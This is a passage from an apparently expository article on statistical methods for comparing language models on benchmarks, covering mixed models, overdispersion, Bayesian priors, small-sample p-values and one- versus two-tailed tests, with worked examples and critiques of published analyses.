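The study also reports that the verdicts on significance were the same with one run as with three. One reason it gives is that none of the intervals for the seven comparisons with Grok-4 crossed zero. But the interval for o3-mini includes an odds ratio of 1, which is zero in log-odds. The verdicts may still have been stable, because a comparison can be non-significant with both one run and three.

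### What NIST found with 22 models

NIST applied generalized linear mixed models, the family that includes the logistic version, to 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to plain averages. Confidence intervals were widest with one score per question, narrower with several answers averaged per question, and narrowest with the mixed model. The mixed model's gain over averaging depends on additional assumptions, and NIST claims it only when the mixed model is well specified. An analyst who gets a much narrower interval this way should check those assumptions before relying on it.

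The fitted question effects showed that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. This may mean that different questions are hard for people than for language models, or that the labels are inaccurate even for people.

NIST also separated variation between questions from variation between answers to the same question. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on both a table task (reading simple tables) and a logic task (judging whether arguments are valid) from BIG-Bench Hard. Despite the similar averages, the models were more consistent on each question in the table task, but their performance varied more from one question to the next. For a single model's score, extra runs would therefore help more on the logic task and extra questions more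 on the table task.

### Overdispersion

With repeated runs, an analyst can store one count for each model and question, such as four correct answers in five runs for model A on question 1. If the answers are independent and each is correct with the same probability *p*, the count follows a binomial distribution with variance *np*(1 − *p*), where *n* is the number of runs. Counts are overdispersed when they vary more than this around the values the statistical model predicts.

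Whether that happens depends on how good the predictions are. The Rasch model, which comes from the analysis of school and psychological tests, uses only two terms:

logit(p_mi) = θ_m + β_i

Here θ_m is the ability of model m and β_i is the easiness of question i. This is a logistic mixed model without an interaction, so a model with greater ability must have a better chance on every question. That does not hold for real models. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard. Two versions of Mistral 7B differed by only 17 correct answers overall, but on a task about humorous names, one led by about 30 points when the right option was A, and the other led by about 35 points when it was C.

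Buran and Čadek (2026), in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, extend the Rasch model with a beta-binomial distribution. Each combination of model and question gets its own probability, drawn from a beta distribution centred on the Rasch prediction. A single number κ controls how tightly these probabilities cluster around the predictions, and the variance of a count becomes

*np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)/(κ + 1)]

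With five runs and κ = 4, the variance is 1.8 times the binomial one. The factor in brackets is the design effect again, with 1/(κ + 1) as the correlation between repeated answers. When κ is very large, the model is almost binomial. On the mathematics benchmark AIME 2025 and the agent benchmark Toolathlon, the extension fitted the data much better. The ranking of agents hardly changed (correlation of at least 0.995), but the standard analysis had substantially understated the uncertainty.

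*HoF-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of finding known security flaws in software, repeats the exercise with four passes per model and flaw. The beta-binomial version beat the binomial one by 155 units of estimated predictive accuracy, with a standard error of 21. Letting some flaws separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others added nothing. (The explanation of κ there contains a slip. A small κ means that repeated passes agree more than independent coin flips would, not less.)

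In these statistical models, overdispersion means that a language model's answers to the same question are too consistent across runs, which is easy to get wrong because the word suggests erratic runs. For example, if the Rasch formula predicts 60% and the language model solves the question in all five runs, its answers agree more than five independent draws at 60% usually would. A model-by-question interaction produces this pattern. *A comparison of observation-level random effect and Beta-Binomial models for modelling overdispersion* (Harrison, 2015) describes an alternative remedy from ecology, giving every data point its own random effect. When each data point is one language model's count of correct answers on one question, this is the same as the `(1|model:question)` term, so an analyst who has included that term has already dealt with most of the problem. Neither remedy accounts for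 a slow server that lowers all the scores in a run, which still needs a run term.

Ignoring the correlation can make intervals much too narrow. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates the error rates of AI judges from their repeated verdicts on the same items. On one of its two data sets, binomial intervals were about twelve times narrower than beta-binomial ones. The binomial version underestimated the judges' total error rate in all 42 settings, and the beta-binomial version did so in 26 of them.

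### Bayesian versions and what priors do

A Bayesian mixed model has the same terms, but the analyst also supplies a prior distribution for each unknown quantity, including the standard deviations of the random effects. The software then draws thousands of combinations of values, favouring those that fit both the data and the priors. These draws represent the posterior distribution. They make marginal means easy to compare, because the software can calculate both language models' average accuracy in each draw and subtract one from the other.

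*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides a framework and software for this from the UK AI Security Institute. It is designed for agent evaluations in which one task can cost hundreds of dollars and there may be fewer than 20 results. The main attraction is shrinkage, which uses information from related tasks to inform an estimate based on only a handful of tasks.

The benefit disappears with plenty of data. Luettgau and colleagues estimate Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on 1,257 coding questions at 47%, with a 95% interval from 44% to 49%, and the ordinary formula gives 44% to 50%. The conventional error bars that they describe as misleadingly narrow show one standard error, so they are always about half as wide as a 95% interval.

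Their agent example uses GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with about ten attempts per task. Most tasks were always or never solved, and a beta-binomial version again fitted better than a binomial one. The binomial version had no term for a model's particular strength on a task, and this missing interaction may explain much of the difference in fit here too.

Priors help most when the data contain little information about a quantity. If a model solves every question, its estimated log-odds are infinite without a prior. Psycholinguists have the same problem when a response they are counting never occurs in a condition, and *The effects of semantic similarity on Mandarin speakers’ referential expressions* switches to a Bayesian model for that reason. The standard deviation between runs can also be hard to estimate. Ordinary software may estimate it as exactly zero, while a prior keeps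 it positive and rules out absurdly large values. The Bayesian interval for A's lead also accounts for the remaining uncertainty about this standard deviation.

With few runs, however, the prior largely determines the result. Luettgau and colleagues call their priors mildly informative, but they give several standard deviations a half-normal prior with scale 0.1 in log-odds, which puts 95% of its probability below 0.2. In their own example, the coding and reasoning scores, 47% and 84%, are 1.8 apart in log-odds. That example has thousands of answers, so the prior has little effect. With 20 answers in each domain and a standard deviation of 0.2 between domains, shrinkage would remove more than four-fifths of the difference.

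The same distribution, used as a prior for run-level variation in the comparison of A and B, would make a standard deviation above 2 points very unlikely. That may be reasonable for repeated runs on a stable server. It would be badly wrong for separately trained copies like the three Greek-reasoning models, whose scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The interval for the gap would then be too narrow. Analysts with few runs should repeat the analysis with a wider prior and report both results.

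### The probability that A is better

The posterior gives a direct answer to the question most readers have, which is how likely it is that A is the better model. It is the share of draws in which A's average accuracy is higher. For A's lead of 3.5 points with a standard error of 2.0, normal approximations give:

| Prior for the true gap | Estimated gap | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|
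| Flat (all gaps equally plausible) | 3.5 points | 96% |
| Normal, centred on 0, standard deviation 5 points | 3.0 points | 95% |
| Normal, centred on 0, standard deviation 2 points | 1.8 points | 89% |

The two-tailed p-value for the same data is 0.08. With a flat prior, the remaining 4% is half of that, but the two numbers mean different things because only the p-value assumes that the models are equal. With an informative prior, the posterior probability would generally no longer be half the p-value.

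The same draws also give the probability that A leads by more than 2 points, which is 77% with the flat prior. To test whether two models are close enough to be interchangeable, we can use the draws to find the probability that the gap is within, say, 1 point either way. Luettgau and colleagues suggest instead treating two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Two models can pass that test just because one has a small sample and therefore a wide interval. For example, a model that solves 10 of 20 questions and another that solves 50 of 100 would pass, although the 95% interval for the gap extends 24 points in each direction.

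A posterior probability does not guarantee a particular false positive rate. Suppose an analyst uses a flat prior and names a winner whenever either model has more than a 95% probability of being better. If the two models are equal, the analyst will name a winner 10% of the time.

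## Getting a p-value from few runs

A p-value has a known false positive rate if the analyst compares the lead with the right distribution, but that distribution is hard to determine with few runs. For a linear mixed model, lme4 prints A's lead, its standard error and the ratio of the two. It deliberately omits a p-value because it is often unclear how much independent information the standard error is based on. Analysts can calculate one in several ways, and the results can differ by a factor of two or more.

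### The test on run averages

The Wald z test divides the estimate by its standard error and compares the result with a standard normal distribution. For A and B, without a run term, that gives 3.5/2.0 = 1.75 and a two-tailed p-value of 0.080. The test treats the standard error as exactly known. Here, allowing for its uncertainty only raises the p-value to 0.082, because the standard error comes from 200 paired differences. A standard error from ten run scores is much less certain.

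The t distribution allows for this. It resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails, and they get heavier as the degrees of freedom fall. Ten run scores leave 8 degrees of freedom, because estimating the two models' averages uses up two. A's scores have a variance of 5.875 squared points and B's 5.375, so

t = 3.5 / √(5.875/5 + 5.375/5) = 3.5 / 1.5 = 2.33

The p-value is 0.048, whereas the normal distribution would give 0.020. These ten scores happen to vary a little more than scores from independent answers usually do. If their variance had matched the sampling variance in the example, the standard error would have been 1.41 points, giving t = 2.47 and a p-value of about 0.038.

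The same data give a p-value of 0.048 in the test on run scores and 0.080 in the paired test, and both are correct. All ten runs use the same questions, so the scatter of the run scores can't reflect the choice of questions, and 0.048 is a p-value for benchmark accuracy. The paired test treats the choice of questions as random, so its 0.080 is a p-value for generalized accuracy.

The mixed model with fixed questions gave a smaller p-value for benchmark accuracy, 0.013, mainly because it estimates the sampling variance from all 2,000 answers. The test on run averages uses less information, but it allows for effects that shift a whole run.

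### Why more questions don't help

If runs do shift, only the runs can show by how much. Suppose each run shifts by a standard deviation of 2 points, and the benchmark is so large that no other source of chance matters:

| Runs per model | Degrees of freedom | Standard errors needed for p = 0.05 | Typical lead needed | False positives if the analyst uses 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4.30 | 8.6 points | 19% |
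| 3 | 4 | 2.78 | 4.5 points | 12% |
| 5 | 8 | 2.31 | 2.9 points | 9% |
| 10 | 18 | 2.10 | 1.9 points | 7% |

Few runs hurt twice, since the standard error is larger and the analyst also knows it less well.

The same limit applies to the top-level unit of any design. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) compares language models with brain activity in English, Chinese and French, and tests whether the match depends on how different the languages are. Three languages give at most three distinct distances for each kind of model, which leaves about one degree of freedom however many people take part. The paper warns that the usual mixed-model p-value overstates confidence, and adds a bootstrap that resamples whole languages 10,000 times. This helps, but three languages allow only ten different resamples, so the bootstrap can't make up for having so few languages.

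### Satterthwaite and Kenward–Roger

For generalized accuracy with a run term, the squared standard error combines a part estimated from 200 questions with a part estimated from ten runs. Neither 199 nor 8 degrees of freedom is right. Satterthwaite's method finds a compromise:

ν = 2V² / Var(V)

Here ν is the degrees of freedom, V is the squared standard error, and Var(V) measures how uncertain that estimate is. For A and B, V is 4.25 squared points and most of its uncertainty comes from the runs. The formula gives about 25 degrees of freedom, which leads to a p-value of 0.10, compared with 0.09 from the z test. If the run-level variance were larger, the degrees of freedom would fall towards 8.

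The Kenward–Roger method makes a similar calculation and also enlarges the standard error to correct for small samples. Kuznetsova, Brockhoff and Christensen's *lmerTest Package* describes an add-on to lme4 that provides both methods in R. The add-on covers only linear mixed models. For logistic mixed models, lme4 itself prints p-values, but they come from Wald z-tests.

Software can also drop the correction automatically. Mandujano Reyes points out that emmeans, the package for marginal means, switches to the z test by default when the data have more than 3,000 rows. That made no difference for the six models on MMLU-Pro, where the degrees of freedom were in the thousands. But with eight runs each, A and B would have more than 3,000 rows and, if run-level variance matters, only 14 degrees of freedom.

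### Comparing two fits

A likelihood-ratio test doesn't use the standard error. The analyst fits the mixed model twice, with and without the fixed effect for the language model, and compares how probable each fit makes the data:

LR = 2 × (ln L₁ − ln L₀)

L₁ is the likelihood with the effect and L₀ is the likelihood without it. If A and B are equally good and the sample is large, LR follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each coefficient removed. When A and B are compared without a run term, LR is 3.05 and the p-value is again 0.08.

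Both fits have to use maximum likelihood. lme4 defaults to restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which estimates variances better in small samples, but REML likelihoods are not comparable between models with different fixed effects. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses REML for its estimates and correctly refits with maximum likelihood for the tests.

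The chi-squared distribution is a large-sample approximation, so the test has the same weakness as the z test. Applied to the ten run scores alone, it gives a p-value of 0.023 instead of 0.048, and it would find a difference between two equally good models about 9% of the time.

The parametric bootstrap replaces the chi-squared distribution with simulation. The analyst fits the mixed model without the effect, uses its variance estimates to simulate perhaps 10,000 data sets in which A and B are equally good, and fits the model with and without the effect to each. The p-value is the share of simulated LR values at least as large as the observed one. The method needs no degrees of freedom and also works for logistic mixed models, though 20,000 fits can take hours. The simulated data are only as realistic as the variance estimates. If the software has estimated the run-level variance at zero,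 the simulations leave out the possibility of a bad run.

### When the run variance comes out as zero

Scores often vary between runs no more than they would if all answers were independent. Because a variance can't be negative, the software then sets the run-level variance to zero, and lme4 reports a singular fit. An estimate of zero doesn't show that runs have no effect on scores.

An estimate of zero from three runs of each model is very weak evidence for that conclusion. In the example, the estimate would be zero about 59% of the time if there were no run-level variance, and about 31% of the time if the run-level standard deviation were 2 points. A zero is therefore only about twice as likely in the first case. With five runs of each model, the percentages are 57% and 19%, so a zero is about three times as likely.

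Mandujano Reyes ran into the same problem with groups of questions. The first version of a simulation contained weak clustering, but the software estimated both variance components at zero. This reduced the mixed model to an ordinary regression with no clustering.

After a singular fit, the standard error for A's lead leaves out run-level variance, and Satterthwaite's method gives about 199 degrees of freedom, as if the runs did not matter. For some other quantities, the method gives too few. *Degrees-of-Freedom Approximations for Conditional-Mean Inference in Random-Lot Stability Analysis* (Karl, Rushing and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for confidence limits on individual drug production lots, when the estimated variance between lots was close to zero. Satterthwaite and Kenward–Roger both gave 1 degree of freedom, so the limit lay 6.31 standard errors from the estimate. The containment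 method, which counts degrees of freedom from the study design, gave 111, so the limit lay only 1.66 standard errors away. The equivalent in a benchmark would be a prediction for one particular trained copy of a model, so the drop to 1 degree of freedom should not affect a test of the average gap.

Dropping the run term after a singular fit changes nothing, because a term with zero variance has no effect. There are better responses:

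- For a claim about benchmark accuracy, use the test on run averages. It never needs a separate estimate of the run-level variance.
- For generalized accuracy, count the degrees of freedom from the runs. With 8 instead of 199, the p-value for A's lead rises from 0.08 to 0.12. This is cautious if the runs really don't shift, and it still leaves the standard error too small if they do.
- Put in a plausible value from elsewhere and see whether the conclusion survives. A run-level standard deviation of 2 points would raise the standard error to 2.4 points and the p-value to 0.14.
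- Pool the estimate over more models.

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) is a good example of pooling. It trained a small language model in 16 configurations, 15 of them with two seeds and one with five. Two seeds say almost nothing about the variance of one configuration, but the study combined them all:

σ² = (4s² + ½ Σδ²) / 19

Here s² is the variance of the five runs, and δ is the difference between the results of the two seeds for each of the other configurations. The five runs contribute 4 degrees of freedom and each pair contributes one, for a total of 19. The estimated standard deviation was 0.0036 nats (a unit of prediction error). Before the second seed was available, the study had to estimate the noise from the spread of the effects, assuming that most of them were zero. This gave a standard error of 0.0102 nats for an effect, more than five times what the repeated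 runs imply for one seed.

Pooling assumes that all the configurations vary equally and independently. The paper says that two seeds are too few to establish either, and that the configurations' errors may be correlated because they shared training data. For benchmark runs, the assumption seems reasonable for models on the same server, but much less so when one model is an agent that often hits a time limit and another is not.

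*Causal Interventions* began with a mixed model that had the maximal random effects and removed slopes until the model converged, which left only random intercepts. The tests that follow assume the removed slopes were zero, but the failure to converge shows only that the data couldn't support estimating them.

### Mixed models for trained systems

Early proposals to use mixed models in machine learning were about training runs. *DECoVaC* (2019) suggested comparing architectures using a mixed model with terms for the optimizer, the settings, the seed and the rerun. The best-known proposal, *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023), uses a likelihood-ratio test to check whether a new system beats a baseline across many training configurations, instead of only in the best one.

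Their main example is BART+R3F, a method of fine-tuning a language model to summarize text, which a public leaderboard listed as the best for its task. They retrained it on news articles and scored the summaries by Rouge-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. The best version scored 44.72 and the best baseline 44.15, with p < 0.0001. Then they included all 30 configurations from the original paper's grid (three values of a penalty called λ, two types of noise and five seeds). BART+R3F's average score fell to 41.06, while the baseline stayed at 44.15. The p-value was again below 0.0001, but this time in favour of the baseline.

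The reversal is striking, but the second p-value is far too small for a general claim about the method. The statistical model has a random effect for each article but none for the trained system, so it treats thousands of summaries from one trained system as separate evidence about the method. In Hagmann and colleagues' own variance analysis, differences between values of λ have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and there are only three values. If these three are treated as a sample from a wider range of settings, their average has a standard error of about 2.9 points. The baseline's lead of 3.1 points is barely more than one standard error, and the p-value on 2 degrees of freedom would be about 0.4.

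If the claim concerns only those three values of λ, the seeds are the main source of chance variation. They contribute a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so the baseline's advantage over the grid's average looks real. But a practitioner would choose the λ that works best rather than average over the grid, and Hagmann and colleagues conclude that success with BART+R3F depends on finding it.

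A tutorial by Riezler and Hagmann has a similar example from machine translation. With three seeds, fine-tuning on human error markings beat the baseline on very long sentences (p = 0.0003). When they trained 768 versions for each fine-tuning method, covering 256 combinations of settings, none of the differences was significant. Again, the extra versions include settings that a developer would probably reject.

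Others have since used the test. *LMEMs for post-hoc analysis of HPO Benchmarking* (2024) uses it to decide which effects belong in a mixed model comparing methods that search for good training settings. (The likelihood ratio in its formula is inverted.) *Syntax as a Rosetta Stone* (2026) tests whether adding a dictionary and grammatical information to the prompt helps language models translate Coptic. With a random effect for each sentence and one run per setting, it finds that both additions help (p < 0.0001). The paper argues that one run is enough because the seed was fixed. Fixing a seed only hides the variation between seeds, but that variation was probably small here because the models were already trained and always chose the most probable token. The p-value accounts for the uncertainty that comes from testing on a sample of sentences.

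### A competitor's score treated as exact

Many papers run their own system several times and compare it with a single score for the competitor. The usual test is a one-sample t-test:

t = (x̄ − c) / (s / √n)

where x̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the n new runs and c is the competitor's score. The formula treats c as a constant. If the competitor's score came from one run that varies just as much, the correct standard error is √(n + 1) times larger. That factor is 2 with three runs and 3.3 with ten, so extra runs of the new system alone make the omission worse.

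Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use this test in *REALGUARD* to evaluate their new system for classifying requests and responses as safe or harmful. They trained it with three seeds at each of three sizes and compared the average F1 score with that of GuardReasoner, an earlier system. The largest version gained 0.96 points, with t = 14.12 on 2 degrees of freedom and p = 0.005. After they corrected for testing three sizes, all three p-values were 0.012. They state their assumptions, including that GuardReasoner's score is a fixed reference.

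Koa, Chen and colleagues (2025) do the same with ten seeds in *Reasoning on Time-Series for Financial Technical Analysis*. Their system forecasts share prices, and they tested in one direction only whether its errors were lower than those of the second-best model. For the mean squared error they report t = −4.42 and p = 0.0008. (The main results table then shows the best of the ten runs, which is a separate problem.)

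Both papers give enough detail to redo the tests on the assumption that the competitor's single score varies as much as the new system's:

| Comparison | Seeds | Reported p-value | With a competitor that also varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, largest version | 3 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Koa and colleagues, squared error | 10 | 0.0008 | 0.11 |
| Koa and colleagues, absolute error | 10 | below 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

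After correction, the result for squared error is no longer significant, but the one for absolute error clearly is. The three results of Liu and colleagues are barely significant, with corrected p-values of 0.048. If two training methods were equally good, the original form of the test would find a difference 16% of the time with three seeds, and the one-tailed test would declare the new method better 30% of the time with ten seeds.

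Whether the correction is needed depends on the claim. For someone choosing between the published GuardReasoner and a new system, GuardReasoner's score on these benchmarks is fixed, so the reported p-value fairly tests whether the new system would usually beat it if trained again. A claim that one training method is better than the other must also account for chance variation in GuardReasoner's training. Treating the two systems' variation as equal and independent is a rough assumption here, because the new system starts from GuardReasoner's trained weights. All three seeds start from those same weights, so the spread of their scores doesn't measure the chance variation in training them.

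Neither version of the test accounts for the choice of questions. Based on the variation between seeds, the standard error of the 0.96-point gain is about 0.07 points. Wang's rule of thumb, applied to the accuracies and sample sizes that Liu and colleagues report, gives a standard error of roughly 0.27 points for the gap in average accuracy. (The true figure may be lower because the two systems are related.) The gain in average accuracy is only 0.5 points, about two standard errors, so a win for the largest version on new examples is much less certain than a p-value of 0.005 suggests. Koa and colleagues' test likewise applies to new seeds on the same shares over the same period, not to next year's prices.

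## One-tailed and two-tailed tests

The p-values so far for A's lead are two-tailed, meaning they cover gaps in either direction, but "A beats B" is a claim about only one direction. A one-tailed test of that claim reduces the p-value from 0.080 to 0.040, which makes A's lead significant without new data. Whether the analyst may use the one-tailed test depends on what they planned and how they will use the result.

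Write δ for the true gap, A's expected score minus B's. The two tests then differ as follows:

| | Two-tailed | One-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | δ = 0 | δ ≤ 0 |
| Alternative hypothesis | δ ≠ 0 | δ > 0 |
| Significant at the 5% level if | z is below −1.96 or above 1.96 | z is above 1.645 |
| Lead needed with a standard error of 2.0 points | 3.9 points for either model | 3.3 points for A |
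| p-value for A's lead (z = 1.75) | 0.080 | 0.040 |

If the models are equal, either test gives a false positive 5% of the time. The two-tailed test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring each model. The one-tailed test has a 5% chance of wrongly favouring A, and it can't show that B is better, however far B is ahead.

In the t-test on the ten run averages, switching from two tails to one lowers the threshold from 2.31 to 1.86 and A's p-value for benchmark accuracy from 0.048 to 0.024.

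For generalized accuracy, the result depends as much on the variance model as on the number of tails:

| What the standard error includes | Standard error | Two-tailed p-value | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 2.0 points | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| Also the estimated run-level variance (standard deviation 0.8 points), with 25 degrees of freedom | 2.1 points | 0.10 | 0.051 |
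| Also an assumed run-level standard deviation of 2 points | 2.4 points | 0.14 | 0.070 |

Only the first row has a significant one-tailed result. An analyst with a good reason to use a one-tailed test can therefore still reach the wrong conclusion by leaving the run out of the analysis.

### Converting the software's p-value

Mixed-model software normally prints two-tailed p-values. A teaching page from UCLA explains how to convert them to one-tailed values. The one-tailed p-value is half the two-tailed one if the estimate lies in the predicted direction, and one minus that half if it lies in the other direction. If the estimate favors A, a two-tailed p-value of 0.080 becomes 0.040 for someone who predicted that A would win and 0.960 for someone who predicted B.

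Halving the p-value is correct only when the estimate has the predicted sign. R uses the alphabetically first model as its reference, so the row labelled `modelB` gives B's score minus A's, which is −3.5 points. This negative estimate supports a prediction that A would win. An analyst who predicted that B would win and halved the p-value without checking the sign would wrongly report a p-value of 0.040 in favour of B.

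Halving the two-tailed p-value works only if the test statistic has a symmetric distribution under the null hypothesis, as z and t do. With a permutation test, the analyst should count only the shuffled gaps that favour A by at least the observed amount. Some two-tailed tests have the right total error rate but divide it unevenly between the two sides. Gillibert, Bénichou and Falissard (2021) warn in *The case for balanced hypothesis tests and equal-tailed confidence intervals* that, in the worst case, all of the 5% could fall on one side, and they recommend checking each side separately. This matters most for scores near 0% or 100%, where the distribution of the estimate is skewed.

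### Why a test over several models has no direction

The likelihood-ratio test in the previous section gave LR = 3.05 for A and B. This is roughly z², so it doesn't show which model did better. With only two models, the analyst can recover z by taking the square root, 1.75, and giving it the sign of the difference in scores. Similarly, the psychology blog Replication Index points out that F equals t² when there are two groups. The two tests are then identical, except that only t shows which group did better.

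Differences among three or more models have no single sign, and an omnibus test can only show whether any of the models differ. For the six models on MMLU-Pro, it adds up each model's squared distance from the average, so a model far above the average contributes as much as one equally far below. The upper tail of the F distribution therefore includes differences in every direction, which makes halving the p-value meaningless. Some people still call the test one-tailed because its p-value comes from that tail alone. An analyst with a directional claim about several models needs a single comparison that has a sign, such as the new model's score minus the average of the other five.

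Gillibert and colleagues found that researchers often infer a direction from tests that don't test for one. Their main example is Venkatraman's test, which compares two ROC curves (plots of how well a diagnostic score separates sick people from healthy ones). It detects any difference in shape, including curves that cross, but researchers usually want to know which score is better overall. When they simulated two almost equally good scores, the test was significant 94% of the time, and in 44% of all simulations the score that appeared better was the worse one. Of 46 published studies that used the test, 32 took a significant result as evidence that one score was better.

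### The argument for one tail

A one-tailed test matches the claim that model A beats model B, and it needs less data than a two-tailed test. Lakens (2016), in *One-sided tests*, gives the example of a lecturer deciding whether to spend class time on weekly quizzes. The lecturer will keep the quizzes only if they improve exam grades, so the test doesn't need to distinguish between no effect and a harmful one. The same applies to a company that uses model B and would switch to model A only if A is better.

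Lakens calculates that a one-tailed test needs about 79% as much data as a two-tailed test for 80% power at the 5% level, or 158 questions instead of 200. With the existing data on A and B, a one-tailed test would raise the chance of detecting a true lead of 3.5 points from 42% to 54%. Hales (2024), in *One-tailed tests*, adds that a preregistered one-tailed test, whose direction the researcher recorded beforehand, has the same false positive rate as a two-tailed test. Hales considers such tests especially suitable for applied questions and for replicating earlier findings.

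A reader commenting on Lakens's post pointed out that a one-tailed test involves a trade-off, even though its false positive rate is the same as a two-tailed test's. If the quizzes are useless, the lecturer will wrongly keep them 5% of the time with a one-tailed test but only 2.5% of the time with a two-tailed test, because half of the two-tailed test's false positives would suggest that quizzes do harm. The one-tailed test needs less data because it allows twice as many of the errors that affect the decision. A would come out better in a two-tailed test at the 10% level in the same cases as in a one-tailed test at 5%.

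That is a strong reason to use 2.5% for a one-tailed test when readers expect the usual two-tailed standard of 5%. Gillibert and colleagues describe a 2.5% risk of a false finding in each direction as typical, and want researchers to control the two risks separately. In drug trials, as John Overall argued, finding that a drug is worse than placebo leads to the same decision as failing to show that it is better, because the drug stays off the market either way. Only a false finding of benefit puts a useless drug on sale. *One-Sided or Two-Sided ρ-Values* (1991) likewise concludes that one-sided p-values suit trials meant to confirm that a drug works. A's one-tailed p-value of 0.040 is not significant at the 2.5% level, and the two-tailed test at 5% gives the same result.

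### Whether two directions mean two chances of error

Some statisticians object to doubling the p-value even when both directions are of interest. Freedman (2008), in *An analysis of the controversy over classical one-sided tests*, recommends choosing among three conclusions, which here would be that A is better, that B is better, or that the data are inconclusive. Freedman traces the doubling to the null hypothesis of exact equality. Suppose the analyst tests each direction at the 5% level. If A and B are exactly equal, the analyst will wrongly name a winner 10% of the time. But if A is better by even a hundredth of a point, the only error is to name B, which happens less than 5% of the time.

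Rubin (2022), in *That's Not a Two-Sided Test! It's Two One-Sided Tests!*, argues that a researcher who wants to claim that model A is better than model B should halve the two-tailed p-value. Rubin also allows testing both directions at 5% without correcting for multiple tests, as long as each claim rests on its own test, but requires the correction for a claim that the models merely differ. AFNI's *Sidenote on sidedness*, from a brain-imaging group at the US National Institutes of Health, warns instead that two uncorrected one-sided tests necessarily inflate the false positive rate.

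They disagree because they count different errors. AFNI counts any finding of a difference when there is none, while Rubin counts the errors for each directional claim separately. John Tukey argued that exact equality is never plausible. He was surely right about two separately trained language models, so Freedman's way of counting makes sense for them. It makes less sense for one model before and after a server update, because the update may have changed nothing. If so, a company that tests each direction at 5% will report a change 10% of the time.

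A balanced two-tailed test at 5% is equivalent to two one-tailed tests at 2.5%, so after a significant result the analyst can say which model is better. Rubin's article originally said that two-tailed tests do not justify claims about direction, but Rubin withdrew this in a corrected version after a reader raised problems with the article.

### Objections to one tail

*Sciencer's Why one-sided tests in psychology are practically indefensible* (2016), a reply to Lakens, argues that one-tailed tests are calculated incorrectly because the null hypothesis covers every possible advantage for B, but the test uses a distribution centred on a gap of zero. It suggests that a skewed distribution may be needed instead.

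This objection fails because the false positive rate under the null hypothesis is highest when the true difference is zero. If B were truly 2 points better, A's measured score would have to exceed expectations by a further standard error to reach the threshold, and the false positive rate would be 0.4% instead of 5%. A test that limits false positives to 5% at zero therefore limits them to 5% or less for every other difference the null hypothesis allows. The post argues more convincingly that psychologists already draw conclusions from small single studies, and that advice in favour of one-tailed tests gives them another way to make weak results look significant.

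A more serious problem is that a one-tailed test can't support a finding in the other direction. If A scored 10 points below B, the gap would be five standard errors, but we could conclude only that we had not found A to be better. Gillibert and colleagues report that Lombardi and Hurlbert raised this objection and argued that adding a second one-tailed test afterwards doubles the error rate.

Ruxton and Neuhäuser argue in *When should we use one-tailed hypothesis testing?* (2010) that researchers who use a one-tailed test should explain why one direction interests them more and why they would treat a large difference in the unexpected direction the same as a small, nonsignificant difference in the expected direction. The company that already uses B can meet this requirement because it would keep B in both cases. A's developer usually can't, because if a new training method lowered A's score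 by 10 points, the developer would want to know why and would probably warn others about the method.

Many published papers don't give such reasons. The ecology blog Treethinkers (2010) reports two surveys of how common one-tailed tests are. Lombardi and Hurlbert found them in 13% and 24% of the papers with suitable data in two journal years, and Ruxton and Neuhäuser found at least one in 5% of all papers published in *Ecology* in 2008.

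Lakens replies that the researcher can still report the size and direction of the unexpected result, as long as nobody treats it as a test. Testing the new hypothesis then requires new data. Collecting more data is reasonable for quizzes, but it can be expensive when each run of an agent benchmark costs thousands of dollars.

**Unequal tails.** A compromise between the two tests is to divide the 5% unequally. In a follow-up post, Lakens (2016) suggests, for example, 4% for the expected direction and 1% for the other. A then needs a lead of 1.751 standard errors to be significant, and B needs one of 2.33. The power to detect a true 3.5-point lead for A is 50%, so the analyst keeps about two thirds of the gain from a one-tailed test and can still find that B is better. Leventhal (1999), in *Updating the Debate on One- versus Two-Tailed Tests*, made a similar proposal earlier and noted that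 a very uneven split has almost the same power as a one-tailed test. The analyst still has to fix the split in advance. A's lead of 1.750 standard errors narrowly fails with a 4% share but would pass with 4.5%, so an analyst who chose the split after seeing the data could make the result significant.

### Choosing the tail after seeing the scores

If the analyst runs a one-tailed test in favour of whichever model turns out to be ahead, a lead of 1.645 standard errors for either model will count as significant. For equal models, that happens 10% of the time. The rate is also 10% if the analyst starts with a two-tailed test and switches to a one-tailed test whenever the result isn't significant. If the analyst would switch only when A is ahead, perhaps because A is the analyst's own model, the rate is 7.5%, made up of 5% for A and 2.5% for B.

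The University of Edinburgh's *One-Tailed versus Two-Tailed Hypotheses Tests*, a guide for medical students, calls such a switch deceitful as well as unsound. Readers usually can't tell whether it happened. East Carolina University's *One-Tailed NHST* notes that readers are most suspicious when the one-tailed p-value is below 0.05 and the two-tailed one is above it, as with A and B. The developer can address this suspicion with a dated analysis plan that states the model, the direction and the significance level. Nobody predicted A's lead before the runs, so the correct p-value is the two-tailed one, 0.080.

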